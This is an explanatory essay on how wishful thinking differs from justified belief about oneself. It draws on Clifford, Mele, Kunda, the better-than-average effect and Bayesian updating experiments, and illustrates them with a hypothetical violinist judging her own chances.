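# Distinguishing wishful thinking from justified belief about oneself

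## What separates wishful thinking from a justified belief about oneself?

Wishful thinking is believing something at least partly because one wants it to be true. People think wishfully about the weather and elections, and also about their own abilities, character, health and work. A belief is epistemically justified when there is good support for its truth, regardless of whether it is comforting or useful. The two are easy to confuse in beliefs about oneself, because people often want to believe flattering things that are also well supported.

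In his 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief*, the English mathematician W. K. Clifford described a shipowner who is about to send a ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner knows that the ship is old, was not very well built and has often needed repairs. He has begun to doubt that it is seaworthy, but an overhaul would be expensive, so he talks himself out of his doubts. He reminds himself that the ship has survived many voyages and storms, trusts Providence to protect the families on board, and dismisses his suspicions about builders and contractors. By the end he sincerely believes that the ship is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

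Clifford then changes the ending so that the ship is sound and safely makes this voyage and many more. He considers the owner just as guilty as before, because the owner's guilt depends on how he came by his belief, not on luck. This is a moral verdict on a man who risked other people's lives. But the altered case also raises a question that has little to do with guilt, namely what was wrong with the owner's belief if it was true.

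Clifford's answer has two parts, which he does not separate. The shipowner had too little evidence, and he formed his belief by stifling his doubts when he should have investigated. Because both are true of the shipowner, his case cannot show which one makes the belief unjustified. Suppose he had also read a thorough, favourable report from a surveyor, but would have believed the ship was seaworthy whatever the surveyor had written. He would then have enough evidence, but his belief would not be based on it. Even in Clifford's original story, the owner has some evidence in the ship's record of safe voyages, although each voyage also added wear to an old ship. He gave that record as much weight as he needed to believe the ship was seaworthy.

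Suppose a violinist believes that she is good enough to win an audition for a seat in a professional orchestra, which she has wanted since she was a student. She knows how earlier panels ranked her and has recordings of her practice. Her friends tell her that she plays beautifully, and her former teacher, who has sat on many panels, has told her what he thinks of her chances. We can vary this evidence from one version of the example to the next while keeping her wish the same.

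### Motivated reasoning, self-deception and rationalization

Motivated reasoning is reasoning influenced by a wish for a particular conclusion. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning* (Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller, 2025) explains that psychologists usually contrast two kinds of goal: an accuracy goal, the desire to get the answer right, and a directional goal, the desire for a certain answer. One person can have both. The violinist may badly want to know whether she is ready, since the preparation will take months, and also badly want the answer to be yes. Researchers usually keep the term "motivated reasoning" for cases in which the directional goal dominates and shifts the conclusion towards the desired answer.

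The term describes a process, and the process can fail. The violinist may search her recordings for good takes, find too few, and reluctantly conclude that she isn't ready. Wishful thinking, by contrast, depends on what she ends up believing and why, and it can happen with hardly any reasoning. In *Epistemic Justification*, a textbook chapter from Rebus Community, a police officer tells a woman that her husband has been in a terrible car accident, and she immediately believes that he is unharmed, solely because she wants it so much. Few wishful beliefs about one's own talent have so little support, since most people can point to at least a few facts.

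Self-deception is motivated belief that a person keeps up against evidence she has and would otherwise accept. An older tradition in philosophy modelled it on lying to someone else. On that model, the self-deceiver knows the truth and intentionally gets herself to believe the opposite. But it is hard to see how anyone could believe a thing and its opposite at once, or how a trick could work on the person playing it.

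Alfred Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, argued that ordinary self-deception involves neither contradictory beliefs nor any intention to deceive. A wish is enough, because it can bias how a person handles evidence. She may read unwelcome evidence as harmless or even favourable, focus on the pleasant parts of it, or search out obscure support while missing plain signs of the contrary. In one of Mele's examples, Don, an academic, has a paper rejected by a journal and hopes the rejection was a mistake. When he reads the referees' comments, he decides that they misunderstood a difficult point. A few weeks later he rereads everything in a calmer mood and sees that the referees were right.

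Mele gives four conditions which together are enough for self-deception. Applied to the violinist, they are these:

- She is not in fact good enough to win.
- Her wish biases her treatment of data that bear on the matter, or seem to.
- That biased treatment produces her belief, and does so in the normal way and not through some freak chain of causes.
- The data she has at the time support the opposite belief better.

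Mele does not think every case must meet the last condition. If the violinist asks only her friends for an opinion and avoids her teacher, the evidence she has may favour her belief, though she could easily have obtained better evidence against it. He would still call her self-deceived.

Self-deception requires a false belief, because to be deceived is to be mistaken. Mele allows that some self-deception may be going on when a biased belief happens to be true, but the person is then not self-deceived *in believing it*. Clifford's shipowner is therefore self-deceived about his ship if it is rotten but not if it is sound, even though he treats his evidence the same way in both cases. So self-deception is the wrong concept for describing what the two cases have in common.

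Philosophers still disagree about how much a self-deceiver must notice. Van Leeuwen (2013), in *Self-Deception*, holds that she is at some level aware of information that would lead her to the correct belief. His example is a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm will fail, but insists that things are picking up and even takes out a loan. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006), Mele later added the condition that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong. He was replying to critics, some of whom complained that his account did not separate self-deception from wishful thinking. Philosophers on Mele's side distinguish the two by saying that a self-deceiver has more contrary evidence than a wishful thinker, or recognizes contrary evidence that a wishful thinker does not. A violinist who has heard nothing discouraging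 and assumes the best is thinking wishfully. If her teacher has told her plainly that her rhythm is too unsteady, and she has decided that he is out of touch, she may be deceiving herself.

Rationalization is looking for reasons to support a conclusion that one already favours on other grounds. The philosopher Josh May gives an example from his own career in *Confessions of a Motivated Reasoner*. He wanted to go on eating meat without alienating his family, and he wanted reasons that fellow ethicists would not dismiss, so he made some up without realizing it at the time. The violinist rationalizes if she first decides that she is good enough and then looks for reasons why the last panel ranked her low, such as the dry acoustics of the hall. Even if the hall really was dry and this hurt her sound, she is still rationalizing, because she settled on her conclusion before she looked for reasons.

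Rationalization, wishful thinking and self-deception overlap, and Ellis (2022), in *Motivated reasoning and the ethics of belief*, treats all three as forms of motivated reasoning. He also asks whether motivated reasoning is always a fault from the standpoint of evidence and truth, a question that can't be answered without specifying the fault.

### Truth, evidence and the reason for believing

Three questions about the violinist's belief can have different answers. Is she good enough to win? Does she have good evidence that she is? Does she believe it because of that evidence?

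In *The Future of an Illusion* (1927), his book on the psychological origins of religion, Sigmund Freud called a belief an illusion when the fulfilment of a wish is prominent among its motives, whether or not the belief is true. Aristotle's belief that vermin develop out of dung was an error but not an illusion, because no wish lay behind it. Columbus's belief that he had found a new sea route to India was both an error and an illusion, because he so much wanted to have found one. A poor girl who believes that a prince will come and marry her has an illusion that may turn out to be true. Freud noted that this has happened in a few cases, though he admitted that illusions which have come true are not easy to find. In his sense, the owner of the sound ship had an illusion that was also correct. Likewise, the violinist's wish to play well does not prove that she plays badly.

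Silva and Oliveira, in *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification*, discuss a standard distinction in the theory of knowledge between having justification to believe something and justifiedly believing it. A person can have the justification without the belief, as the violinist would if she had excellent results but was too anxious to conclude from them that she could win. A person can also have both the evidence and the belief without the belief being properly based on the evidence. Most epistemologists hold that such a belief is not justified, however good the evidence is.

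Setting truth aside for the moment, the violinist's evidence and her reason for believing give four combinations.

| | She believes because of her evidence | She believes because she wants it to be true |
|---|---|---|
| **She has good evidence** | Three panels in a row ranked her second, and this convinces her. Low rankings would have changed her mind. | Three panels in a row ranked her second, but she would have been just as confident if they had ranked her last. |
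| **She lacks good evidence** | She has only her friends' praise, takes it at face value, and would change her mind if they changed theirs. | Three panels in a row ranked her near the bottom, and she is confident anyway. |

The belief may be true or false in each of these cases. Even the violinist with three low rankings could be right, if all three panels judged badly. The violinist who trusts her friends misjudges how much their praise is worth, but not because of a wish. The violinist who would have been confident whatever the panels decided is like the shipowner with the surveyor's report, because an outsider who looked only at her evidence would find nothing to object to.

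Philosophers disagree about whether this last belief is defective. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* recounts Keith Lehrer's well-known case against the majority view. A lawyer's client is accused of eight murders. The lawyer reads in his cards that the client did not commit the eighth, and believes it. He then discovers a complicated but sound argument for the same conclusion. He can see that the argument is sound, but he and everyone else badly want to believe that one murderer has been caught for all eight crimes, and only his faith in the cards can overcome that desire. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge that his client is innocent of the eighth murder. Alvin Goldman disagreed, because it seemed wrong to him to call the belief justified if the cards alone determine it. Goldman's view applies more naturally to the violinist,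 whose confidence would have survived any ranking.

The table simplifies what it takes to believe something because of evidence. Most accounts hold that the evidence must cause or sustain the belief, and Thomas Kelly has suggested that a person's real reasons show in the conditions under which she would go on believing. This gives a rough test with two parts. The first is whether the violinist would still be confident without the wish, and the second is whether poor rankings would have changed her mind. But the wish and the evidence can each be strong enough to sustain her belief alone. She would then pass the first part, because she would stay confident without the wish, but fail the second, because she would also stay confident without the evidence.

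A wish can also affect a belief by changing how someone interprets the evidence. Silva and Oliveira borrow John Turri's case of two jurors who know the same incriminating facts about a defendant. Miss Proper sees that the facts make his guilt overwhelmingly likely. Miss Improper thinks so too, but only because of how she reads tea leaves. Both base their verdict on the facts, but only Miss Proper's belief is justified, because a justified belief must be based on its evidence in the right way. A violinist with one good ranking and two bad ones may sincerely cite the good one as her reason. If her wish makes that ranking seem decisive, she resembles Miss Improper, and an honest report of her reasons will not reveal the wish's influence. Mele's examples are mostly of this kind. The table's two columns are therefore best read as extremes, with much ordinary self-assessment between them.

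### Why beliefs about oneself are a hard case

Several features of beliefs about oneself make the distinction harder to apply than it is for beliefs about, say, ships. The most obvious is that the person always has a stake in the answer. Hutmacher and colleagues regard closeness to a person's self-concept as the most plausible predictor of how much motivated reasoning to expect. On this view, a coffee drinker resists news that coffee is unhealthy more because being a coffee drinker is part of her identity than because she would miss the taste. They caution that this cannot yet count as the whole explanation, because experimenters have found something similar in abstract learning tasks that have no bearing on the self. A musician's belief about her own playing is about as close to her self-concept as a belief can get, so she cannot judge her own audition with the indifference she could bring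 to a stranger's. Clifford thought that even wishing to hold a belief keeps a person from investigating it as fairly as someone in real doubt would.

The words people use for their own qualities are also vague. "Good enough to win" might mean as good as last year's winner, or good enough to win on her best day against a weak field, and the violinist can switch between these meanings without noticing. Mele cites a survey of one million high school seniors, reported by Thomas Gilovich. Seventy percent thought they were above average in leadership, and only 2 percent thought they were below. A quarter put themselves in the top 1 percent for getting along with others. If all the students used the same measure, at most one in twenty-five of that quarter could be right. But "getting along with others" can mean being popular, being kind or avoiding quarrels, and a student who picks the meaning that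 suits her best may be right by her own standard. We cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the excess is wishful and how much comes from the wording.

A clear result would settle some of this, but clear results about oneself can be slow to arrive. The violinist may play only two or three auditions in a year, and a panel that turns her down may not explain why. Between auditions she relies heavily on evidence that only she can have, such as how easily a passage came to her when she practiced alone, or how much of last spring's poor showing was due to nerves. Some of this is real knowledge, but only she selects, remembers and weighs the evidence, so nobody else can correct her if she does it badly.

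Unlike the shipowner's confidence, which had no effect on his ship's timbers, the violinist's may steady her bow arm. In *Bias doesn't always undermine truth*, Katherine Puddifoot makes the related point that when a girl ignores the statistics on her chances of success, her judgement has consequences of its own and need not mislead her.

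## How does a wish change what people conclude about themselves?

A wish usually turns into a belief through a series of smaller choices rather than in one step. The violinist's wish is likely to affect whose opinion she asks for, which concerts she remembers, what she counts as good playing, how hard she looks for faults in a criticism and when she stops looking. She could defend most of these choices if someone asked.

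In *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, the social psychologist Kunda (1990) reviewed experiments on how wishes affect reasoning and argued that people who want a particular conclusion still try to be rational. They draw the conclusion only if they can build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer. The wish affects which memories, beliefs and rules of inference they use. They don't realize that they have used only part of what they know, or that with a different wish they might have justified the opposite conclusion. Kunda borrowed the phrase "illusion of objectivity" for this.

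Kunda's evidence for the limit is that wishes usually move people's opinions only part of the way. In 1959 Leon Festinger and James Carlsmith got people to describe a boring task as very enjoyable and exciting. These people then had a motive to believe what they had said, because otherwise they had misled someone for no good reason. They afterwards rated the task at 1.35 on a scale from −5 to 5, while people without the motive rated it at about −0.45. They had come to like the task only slightly, despite having called it very enjoyable. Kunda also cites an experiment in which David Dunning and two colleagues gave people a training session that praised social skills as the way to succeed in business and played down task skills. The participants then rated their social skills higher and their task skills lower, and people who heard the opposite message did the reverse, but the largest average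 change was 4.3 points on a 100-point scale.

These wishes were mild because the experimenters had only just created them. The violinist has wanted an orchestral seat since she was a student, so her wish may shift her view of herself further. Even a small shift could change her decision if she is close to the point where auditioning makes sense.

### What people look for and what they remember

People can keep a pleasant belief by avoiding finding out whether it is true. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of people at risk of Huntington's disease, an inherited and fatal brain disorder. Before testing, they were optimistic about their chances but reluctant to take the test. Engelmann and colleagues point out that such a study cannot show whether the optimism came from a wish, because nobody varied what the people wanted. To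 test this, an experimenter has to give similar people different wishes and see whether their beliefs diverge.

In 1990, Sanitioso, Kunda and Fong tested whether wanting to have a trait affects which memories people recall about themselves. They led some people to think that extraversion was desirable and others to think that introversion was. When asked for memories of being outgoing or reserved, those led to value introversion tended to recall an introverted memory first, and they recalled more of them. In another study, people led to value introversion were quicker to recall introverted memories and slower to recall extraverted ones. Because the experimenters decided which trait each group would want, the participants' actual personalities are unlikely to explain the difference.

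All of those memories may have been accurate. Most people have been lively at some parties and quiet at others, so an honest search can turn up either kind of memory without producing a false one that the person could notice. A further study found the same limit in people who were already clearly extraverted or clearly introverted. Both groups described themselves as more extraverted when they thought extraversion was better, but the extraverts always rated themselves as considerably more extraverted than the introverts did.

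A wish may also change what people think they did. Kunda describes experiments where people who had learned that brushing their teeth or drinking caffeine was bad for them reported having done it less often recently than people who had learned that it was good for them. She allows that some of them may not have searched their memories selectively, but changed their attitude to toothbrushing without noticing and then worked out how often they must have brushed. The violinist might likewise guess how much she practiced last month from how dedicated she now believes she is.

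### How people define the trait

Even if the violinist remembers her concerts fairly, what she concludes from them depends on what she means by playing well. In *Ambiguity and Self-Evaluation* (2002, reprinted from 1989), Dunning, Meyerowitz and Holzberg study how people use this freedom to choose a definition. In their experiments, as Kunda summarizes them, people were more likely to rate themselves above average on vague traits, which can be understood in several ways, than on precise ones. This tendency shrank when the experimenters supplied a specific definition of a vague trait.

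The survey of a million high school students mentioned earlier fits this pattern. Sixty percent of the students rated themselves above the median in athletic ability, and 6 percent below it. Even fewer rated themselves below average in leadership, and none did in getting along with others. Athletic ability is probably the least vague of these qualities, but schools also test it most publicly, through races and team selections, so the survey cannot separate the effect of vagueness from that of lack of feedback. The experiment that supplied definitions is better evidence because the experimenters changed the wording themselves.

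In five studies, McElwee and Dunning (*Idiosyncratic trait definitions*, 1995) found that people who rated themselves differently on a trait also tended to associate different behavior with it. People who called themselves dominant, for example, emphasized the desirable side of dominance. This does not show whether the definition or the self-rating came first. Someone might adopt a flattering definition because it suits her, or she might have become good at the qualities she had always thought important by working at them for years.

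Dunning, Leuenberger and Sherman (1995) argue that self-serving definitions of success play a crucial role in inflated self-assessments, and mention a survey in which 94 percent of college professors said their work was above average. A professor who cares most about teaching, and teaches well, has some reason to say this. But her definition misleads her when she relies on it where other people set the standard. Similarly, a violinist known for her warm tone may come to see tone as the most important part of good playing, and by that measure she may be excellent. But a panel judging her will use its own measure, and may care more about rhythm.

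### How hard people test the evidence, and when they stop

People also examine unwelcome evidence more closely. McKenna (2024), in *Self-Awareness Processes in Motivated Reasoning*, describes a 1987 study by Kunda in which people read an article linking caffeine in women to fibrocystic disease, a condition of painful breast lumps. Women, who had more to fear from this link, were much more skeptical of the evidence than men, especially if they consumed a lot of caffeine.

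In their 1992 paper *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez studied when people stop testing. The blog Decision Science News quotes the psychologist Dan Gilbert's account of one experiment, in which people learned about a student by turning over cards. Those who liked him kept turning over cards in the hope of finding something nice to say, while those who disliked him stopped after a few.

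In another experiment, Ditto and Lopez had people test their saliva for a supposed enzyme deficiency, using a strip that was really ordinary paper and never changed color. They told some people that the strip would turn green if they were healthy and others that it would turn green if they were ill. The unchanged strip was therefore bad news for the first group and good news for the second. People in the first group took longer to accept the result and were more likely to test themselves again.

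It is reasonable to repeat a test that might be wrong, but repeating it only when the result is bad causes a problem. We can calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose the violinist worries that her rhythm is unsteady and asks a colleague to judge it from a recording. Colleagues get this wrong 20% of the time, whether her rhythm is steady or not. If the first colleague says it is steady, she stops. If not, she asks a second colleague, who doesn't know the first verdict and is just as likely to be wrong, and she accepts the second verdict.

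| | Her rhythm is unsteady | Her rhythm is steady |
|---|---|---|
| First colleague clears her | 20% | 80% |
| First colleague finds a fault, second clears her | 80% × 20% = 16% | 20% × 80% = 16% |
| She ends up cleared | 36% | 96% |

If her rhythm is unsteady, her chance of ending up cleared has risen from 20% to 36%. The strength of a clear result as evidence is measured by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the result is if her rhythm is steady than if it is unsteady. With a single colleague the ratio is 80 to 20, or 4. With the second opinion it falls to 96 to 36, or about 2.7. Someone who initially thought the two possibilities equally likely should be 80% confident that her rhythm is steady after a clear result from one colleague. After a clear result from this procedure, they should be only 73% confident, so the result is still evidence that her rhythm is steady,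 but weaker evidence.

The figure of 2.7 is right for a friend who hears only that she was cleared in the end. The violinist knows which colleague cleared her. If the first one did, the ratio is still 4. If she needed the second, the two verdicts cancel out, because a bad verdict followed by a good one has a 16% chance whether or not her rhythm is steady. She should then be exactly as worried as she was before she asked anybody. She will see this only if she remembers the first verdict and gives it as much weight as the second, and by then she may have decided that the first colleague wasn't listening carefully. If she is willing to ask up to five colleagues and stops at the first good verdict, she has a 67% chance of being cleared even with an unsteady rhythm, and the likelihood ratio for being cleared drops to about 1.5.

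### Anxiety, ambiguity and payment for accuracy

People might fool themselves less if they lost something by it. Engelmann and colleagues tested this in four experiments with 1,116 participants. On each trial, people had to identify which of two kinds of pattern was on a screen, such as a striped patch tilted left or right. One of the two patterns carried a one-in-three chance of either a mild electric shock or a loss of money. People's answers had no effect on whether the shock or loss came, but correct answers could earn them a bonus. The experimenters kept changing which pattern was threatening, so that a habit of answering "left" could not distort the results. They measured wishful thinking as how much more often people correctly identified safe patterns than threatening ones.

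| Participants | What they judged | What they feared | Gap in accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | Tilt of one patch, flashed briefly | Electric shock | About 4 |
| 221 | Tilt of one patch, flashed briefly | Losing 10 pence or £5 | 17 |
| 426 | Overall tilt of eight patches in a row | Losing £1 | 4.4 |
| 409 | Which of two colors most of 100 dots had | Losing £1 | 8.5 |

On average, people were right about 78.0% of the safe patterns and 69.7% of the threatening ones. In the second experiment, they were right 71.2% of the time when there was no money to lose. Under threat, their accuracy fell to 60.3% on threatening patterns but rose to 77.0% on safe ones. This is what one would expect if they were leaning towards the safe answer, and it doesn't fit well with the idea that fear simply made them worse at the task.

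In all four experiments, the gap was wider when the patterns were harder to tell apart. With electric shocks, it was 2.4 points for the easiest patterns and about 8 for the hardest, and only the gap for the hardest was statistically significant. This agrees with Kunda's limit, since clear evidence makes it harder to justify the answer one wants.

Money had a less predictable effect. Before analyzing the data, Engelmann and colleagues had written down a model in which people weigh the comfort of a belief against what it costs them. It implies that the amount of wishful thinking, *W*, is

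*W* = 2σ*qZ* / (*M* + 2λ)

Here *Z* is how bad the shock or loss is, *q* is its probability if the threatening pattern is on the screen, and σ is how much the person suffers from dreading it. *M* is the payment for accuracy, and λ is the mental effort of distorting what one has seen, which is greater when the evidence is clear. The formula predicts that a bigger payment reduces wishful thinking and a bigger threat increases it.

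In the first three experiments, bonuses up to 200 times larger made no measurable difference to wishful thinking. People cared about the money, since they took longer over their answers and reported concentrating harder, but they became no more accurate. Raising the possible loss from 10 pence to £5 made them more anxious but had no statistically significant effect on wishful thinking. These results fit several earlier studies, including one in which payments of up to $50 did not correct football fans' excessive hopes for their team. Engelmann and colleagues revised their model so that people can distort evidence freely up to a limit, which depends on how clear the evidence is, but cannot distort it any further.

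In the experiment with dots, people had up to 40 seconds, so those willing to make an extra effort could count the dots. About 38% said afterwards that they had sometimes counted. These people were more accurate and showed less wishful thinking when the bonus was high. The 53% who never counted showed no such improvement, and the 9% who always counted showed little wishful thinking whatever the bonus. Across all participants, the bonus had no clear effect on wishful thinking. People chose whether to count, so those who did may have differed in other ways, but the improvement among occasional counters was measured by comparing the same people under low and high bonuses.

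So payment seems to help when it leads people to get better evidence, and to do little when they can only think harder about the evidence they have. Similarly, in experiments Kunda reports where people had no preferred answer, those who expected to justify their judgments to others made fewer errors, but only if they knew this before they saw the information. Urging the violinist to be honest with herself about an audition she vaguely remembers would probably help little, but if she has a recording, she can count the late entries.

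The participants were judging patterns, not their own talents. Experiments that gave people news about themselves, such as their IQ test scores, have had mixed results.

### How far people notice

Most people do not notice much of this while it is happening. McKenna ran six studies comparing how much people's wishes and loyalties influenced their judgments with how much influence they reported. In two of them, people's political beliefs affected how they evaluated ballots in a mock political count. People generally reported less influence than their peers saw in them. But they had some awareness of it, because those with the strongest bias tended to report more influence than the others. They may have known they were favoring their own side and thought it proper. McKenna tested this explanation in the last study by rewarding honest answers, and concluded that people had been evaluating the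 ballots honestly.

People can also be confident but wrong about why they hold a view. In an experiment by Geoffrey Cohen that McKenna describes, people generally sided with their own political party on a policy when they knew its position. They denied that the party had influenced them and said they had judged the proposal on its content. The violinist might be just as sincere in saying that she judged her chances on her playing.

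Some of the process may not need conscious thought. McKenna cites an experiment, similar to Festinger and Carlsmith's, in which people with amnesia who could not form new memories changed their attitudes to fit their own behavior about as much as other people did. It seems unlikely that they reached those attitudes by deliberate reasoning.

A person may still know her general tendencies. In the experiments on anxiety, each person's degree of wishful thinking tended to be consistent throughout, and some people leaned towards the threatening answer. Those who said they expect the worst in order to avoid disappointment showed somewhat less wishful thinking, though the link was weak. Engelmann and colleagues take this as a sign that people are at least somewhat aware of which way they lean. A violinist could therefore know that she is an optimist and still be unable to tell whether optimism had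 affected her judgment of her last audition.

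## How can a wishful belief be told from an honest mistake?

People can overrate themselves without wishful thinking. The violinist, for example, might make an honest mistake about her playing because she took her friends' praise at face value, had rarely heard professionals up close, or had met only lenient panels. Most researchers who try to separate such mistakes from wishful thinking study many people at once, starting with how they rank themselves against others.

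### Why most people rate themselves above average

The better-than-average effect is the tendency to rate one's own abilities and character more favorably than the average peer's. *The Better-Than-Average Effect in Comparative Self-Evaluation* (Zell, Strickhouser and colleagues, 2019) combined 291 samples from 124 articles, with over 950,000 participants. On average, people rated themselves 0.78 standard deviations above the point representing an average person, which is close to what psychologists conventionally call a large effect. They seem to believe these ratings, since they will bet money on outranking others in a test.

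Some findings suggest a wish rather than an honest mistake. The effect is larger for personality traits (0.89) than for abilities (0.51), which are easier to check. In one experiment that Zell and colleagues describe, people who had just received bad feedback about their intelligence showed a larger effect than people who had received none. In three samples that allowed a direct comparison, European Americans rated themselves much more favorably than East Asians did on individualistic traits such as independence (1.20 against 0.41), but the two groups hardly differed on traits such as loyalty (0.96 against 1.03). People may rate themselves highest on the traits their culture values.

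Other findings fit wishful thinking less well. In seven samples that asked about both easy and hard abilities, people put themselves well above average on the easy ones (1.10) and below average on the hard ones (−0.52), though most people would presumably like to be good at juggling or programming too. Zell and colleagues explain this by egocentrism, meaning that people focus on how well they do something and forget that others find it just as easy or hard. People also rate randomly chosen strangers as above average, perhaps because any individual seems more appealing than a faceless group. But this can't be the full explanation either, because people still rated themselves above an average person when the experimenters had described that person using the participants' own earlier self-ratings.

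### Why a majority can reasonably think they are above average

Benoît and Dubra (2007) argue in *Overconfidence?* that most people can have good evidence that they are above the median, even though most people cannot be above it. They therefore reject the assumption, shared by all the explanations above, that something has gone wrong when most people rate themselves above average.

Suppose 100 violinists, half of them skilled, take a test. All 50 skilled violinists pass, and so do 20 of the unskilled ones. A violinist who knows only these figures and that she passed should put the chance that she is in the top half at 50 in 70, or about 71%. If we ask each violinist whether she is probably above average, the 70 who passed will say yes, and all of them will have reasoned correctly. Twenty of them will be wrong, but they have the same evidence as the 50 who are right, so we don't need wishful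 thinking to explain their error.

Averaging everyone's confidence shows that nobody has misjudged the evidence. The 70 people who passed are 71% confident that they are in the top half, and the 30 who failed are 0% confident. The average is 50%, which matches the share of people who are in the top half. If those who passed were 90% confident instead, the average would be 63%, and the group would be overconfident. A survey that asks only whether people are above average can't distinguish these two groups, because 70% say yes in both.

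In Benoît and Dubra's example, drivers fall into three equally large groups, whose chances of causing an accident in a given period are 80%, 40% and zero. After one period, 60% of all drivers have caused no accident, and each of them should think there is a 5 in 9 chance of being in the safest group. In a Swedish survey, 77% of drivers thought they were safer than the median. Benoît and Dubra claim only that this figure is not evidence either way about whether those drivers were right to be so confident.

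Their argument also covers hard tasks. If a test is so difficult that only 20 of the 50 skilled violinists pass and none of the other 50 do, 80 people fail. Thirty of those 80 are skilled, so each person who failed should think she has a 37.5% chance of being in the top half, and 80% of the group will reasonably rate themselves below average. In *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011), Benoît and Dubra therefore treat high self-ratings on easy tasks and low ones on hard tasks as consistent with the same rational process.

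This excuse has limits. In the survey of high school students described earlier, a quarter put themselves in the top 1% for getting along with others. If each of them thought this more likely than not, the average confidence across all the students would be at least 12.5%, when it should be 1%. At most 2% of students could reasonably be that confident. But the students may have meant something weaker. A student who is very unsure of her rank could name the top 1% merely because it seemed slightly more likely than any other percentile. Benoît and Dubra point out that if people answer in a way like this, even 99% of them could put themselves in the top 1% without any error.

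Researchers can get around this by asking for more than a rank. Benoit, Dubra and Moore, in *Does the better-than-average effect show that people are overconfident?*, ran two experiments with easy quizzes, using tests derived from this reasoning. People still placed themselves higher than a rational population interested only in money could have. So the objection doesn't explain all overconfidence. What remains may still be an honest mistake, since people can be bad at weighing evidence even when they have no stake in the answer.

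Overconfidence that lasts for years can still be an honest mistake, even though we might expect experience to correct it. Lemoine's *Rationally misplaced confidence* (2024) shows mathematically that lasting overconfidence can arise among people who learn from every result exactly as they should. In the model, people who think they are able put in more effort, and their effort affects how much their results vary and so how much they learn from them. For example, a confident violinist may take on harder pieces and play them brilliantly one week and badly the next. If she then learns less about her ability from each performance than she would from a safe, steady program, she will be slower to discover that she has overrated herself than a timid colleague will be to discover that he has underrated himself.

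### The mark a wish should leave

Since overconfidence can have innocent causes, researchers have looked at how people change their minds when they get news about themselves. Bayes' rule says how far they should. In its simplest form it uses odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 50% corresponds to odds of 1 and 75% to odds of 3. The rule is

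new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

where the likelihood ratio measures how strong the news is, as it did for the colleagues' verdicts on her rhythm.

Suppose the violinist thinks there is a 50% chance that she is in the top half of her group, and she gets reports on this that are right 75% of the time. A good report should multiply her odds by 3 and a bad one should divide them by 3, so one of each should leave her at 50%. If she believes good news more readily because she wants it to be true, the two reports no longer cancel out. For example, if she gives bad news half weight, she multiplies her odds by the square root of one third, about 0.58, instead of one third. One good and one bad report then leave her with odds of 3 × 0.58, or about 1.73, which is a confidence of 63%.

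| Weight on good news | Weight on bad news | Confidence after one good and one bad report | Confidence after ten of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Full | 50% | 50% |
| Half | Half | 50% | 50% |
| Full | Half | 63% | 99.6% |

Someone who gives half weight to all news learns too slowly but doesn't drift in either direction. Economists call this conservatism, and it doesn't have to involve a wish. Balanced evidence can make someone nearly certain only if they give more weight to one side of it.

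Unequal weights don't always protect a false belief, but they can do more damage when the feedback is less reliable. If the violinist is really in the bottom half, three quarters of her reports will be bad, and her confidence will tend to fall even if she gives each bad one half weight, though the logarithm of her odds will fall only a quarter as fast as it should. If the reports are right only two times in three, the good ones will exactly offset the bad ones, and her confidence will stay the same on average. If they are right 60% of the time, she will tend to become more confident, even though most of the reports are bad.

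It matters that both kinds of news are equally strong, because people can have good reasons to distrust a critic. Suppose the violinist is 90% confident that she plays well, based on long experience. She asks a stranger who she thinks is equally likely to be a competent judge, right 90% of the time, or to be guessing. If he says she plays badly, she should lower her estimate of the chance that he is competent to 26%. If he says she plays well, she should raise it to 62%. She would be following Bayes' rule in both cases, though an onlooker might accuse her of dismissing his criticism because she disliked it.

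Although she can justifiably trust the critic less than she would have trusted a flatterer, his verdict should still change her confidence that she plays well. Allowing for the chance that he is guessing, criticism from him is 7/3 times as likely if she plays badly as if she plays well, and praise is 7/3 times as likely if she plays well. Criticism should therefore lower her confidence from 90% to 79%, and praise should raise it to 95%. Both change her odds by the same factor.

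In the doctoral dissertation *Believe what you will*, Jettinghoff tested whether motivated reasoning in general could be explained away as care with claims that contradict what people already know. People with strong prior evidence who were only being careful would have no need for weak evidence on their own side. In four studies, people doubted good evidence against the beliefs they preferred, but they also treated anecdotes and the opinion of a single non-expert as real evidence when these were favorable.

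### Experiments with good and bad news about oneself

To compare how people respond to equally strong good and bad news, an experimenter has to control how reliable the news is and tell them. *Managing Self-Confidence* (Mobius, Niederle and colleagues, 2011) did this with students who took a four-minute IQ test and then estimated the chance that they had scored in the top half. Each student received four reports on whether they had, each with a 75% chance of being right, and gave a new estimate after every one. To explain the error rate, the experimenters said that each report came from either "Wise Bob," who always told the truth, or "Joke Bob," who answered at random.

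The students had a financial reason to give honest estimates. They could win $3 either by having scored in the top half or through a lottery, and they had to state how high the lottery's odds must be for them to prefer it. A student who is 70% sure she scored in the top half should choose the lottery when it offers more than a 70% chance. This works less well if she enjoys betting on herself, and *Belief Elicitation When More Than Money Matters* addresses the problem that people may care about more than the prize. But a steady liking for betting on herself would raise all her estimates, so it would distort her initial estimate more than the comparison between her responses to good and bad news.

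In the main sample of 656 students, Mobius and colleagues found that students adjusted their beliefs too little (conservatism) and responded more to good news than to bad. If the correct weight is 1, the students gave good reports a weight of 0.37 and bad reports 0.30. Those who received two good and two bad reports had learned nothing about their rank, yet they were significantly more confident at the end than at the start. High scorers were just as biased as low scorers, which makes it less likely that the bias came from poor reasoning skills. About 10% of students were willing to pay to avoid finding out for certain which half they were in.

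This bias is much weaker than the one in the table above. With weights of 0.37 and 0.30, one good and one bad report would raise a student's confidence from 50% to 52%, and ten of each would raise it to about 68%, if she carried over her earlier confidence in full each time. The students' larger failing was learning too little from any news.

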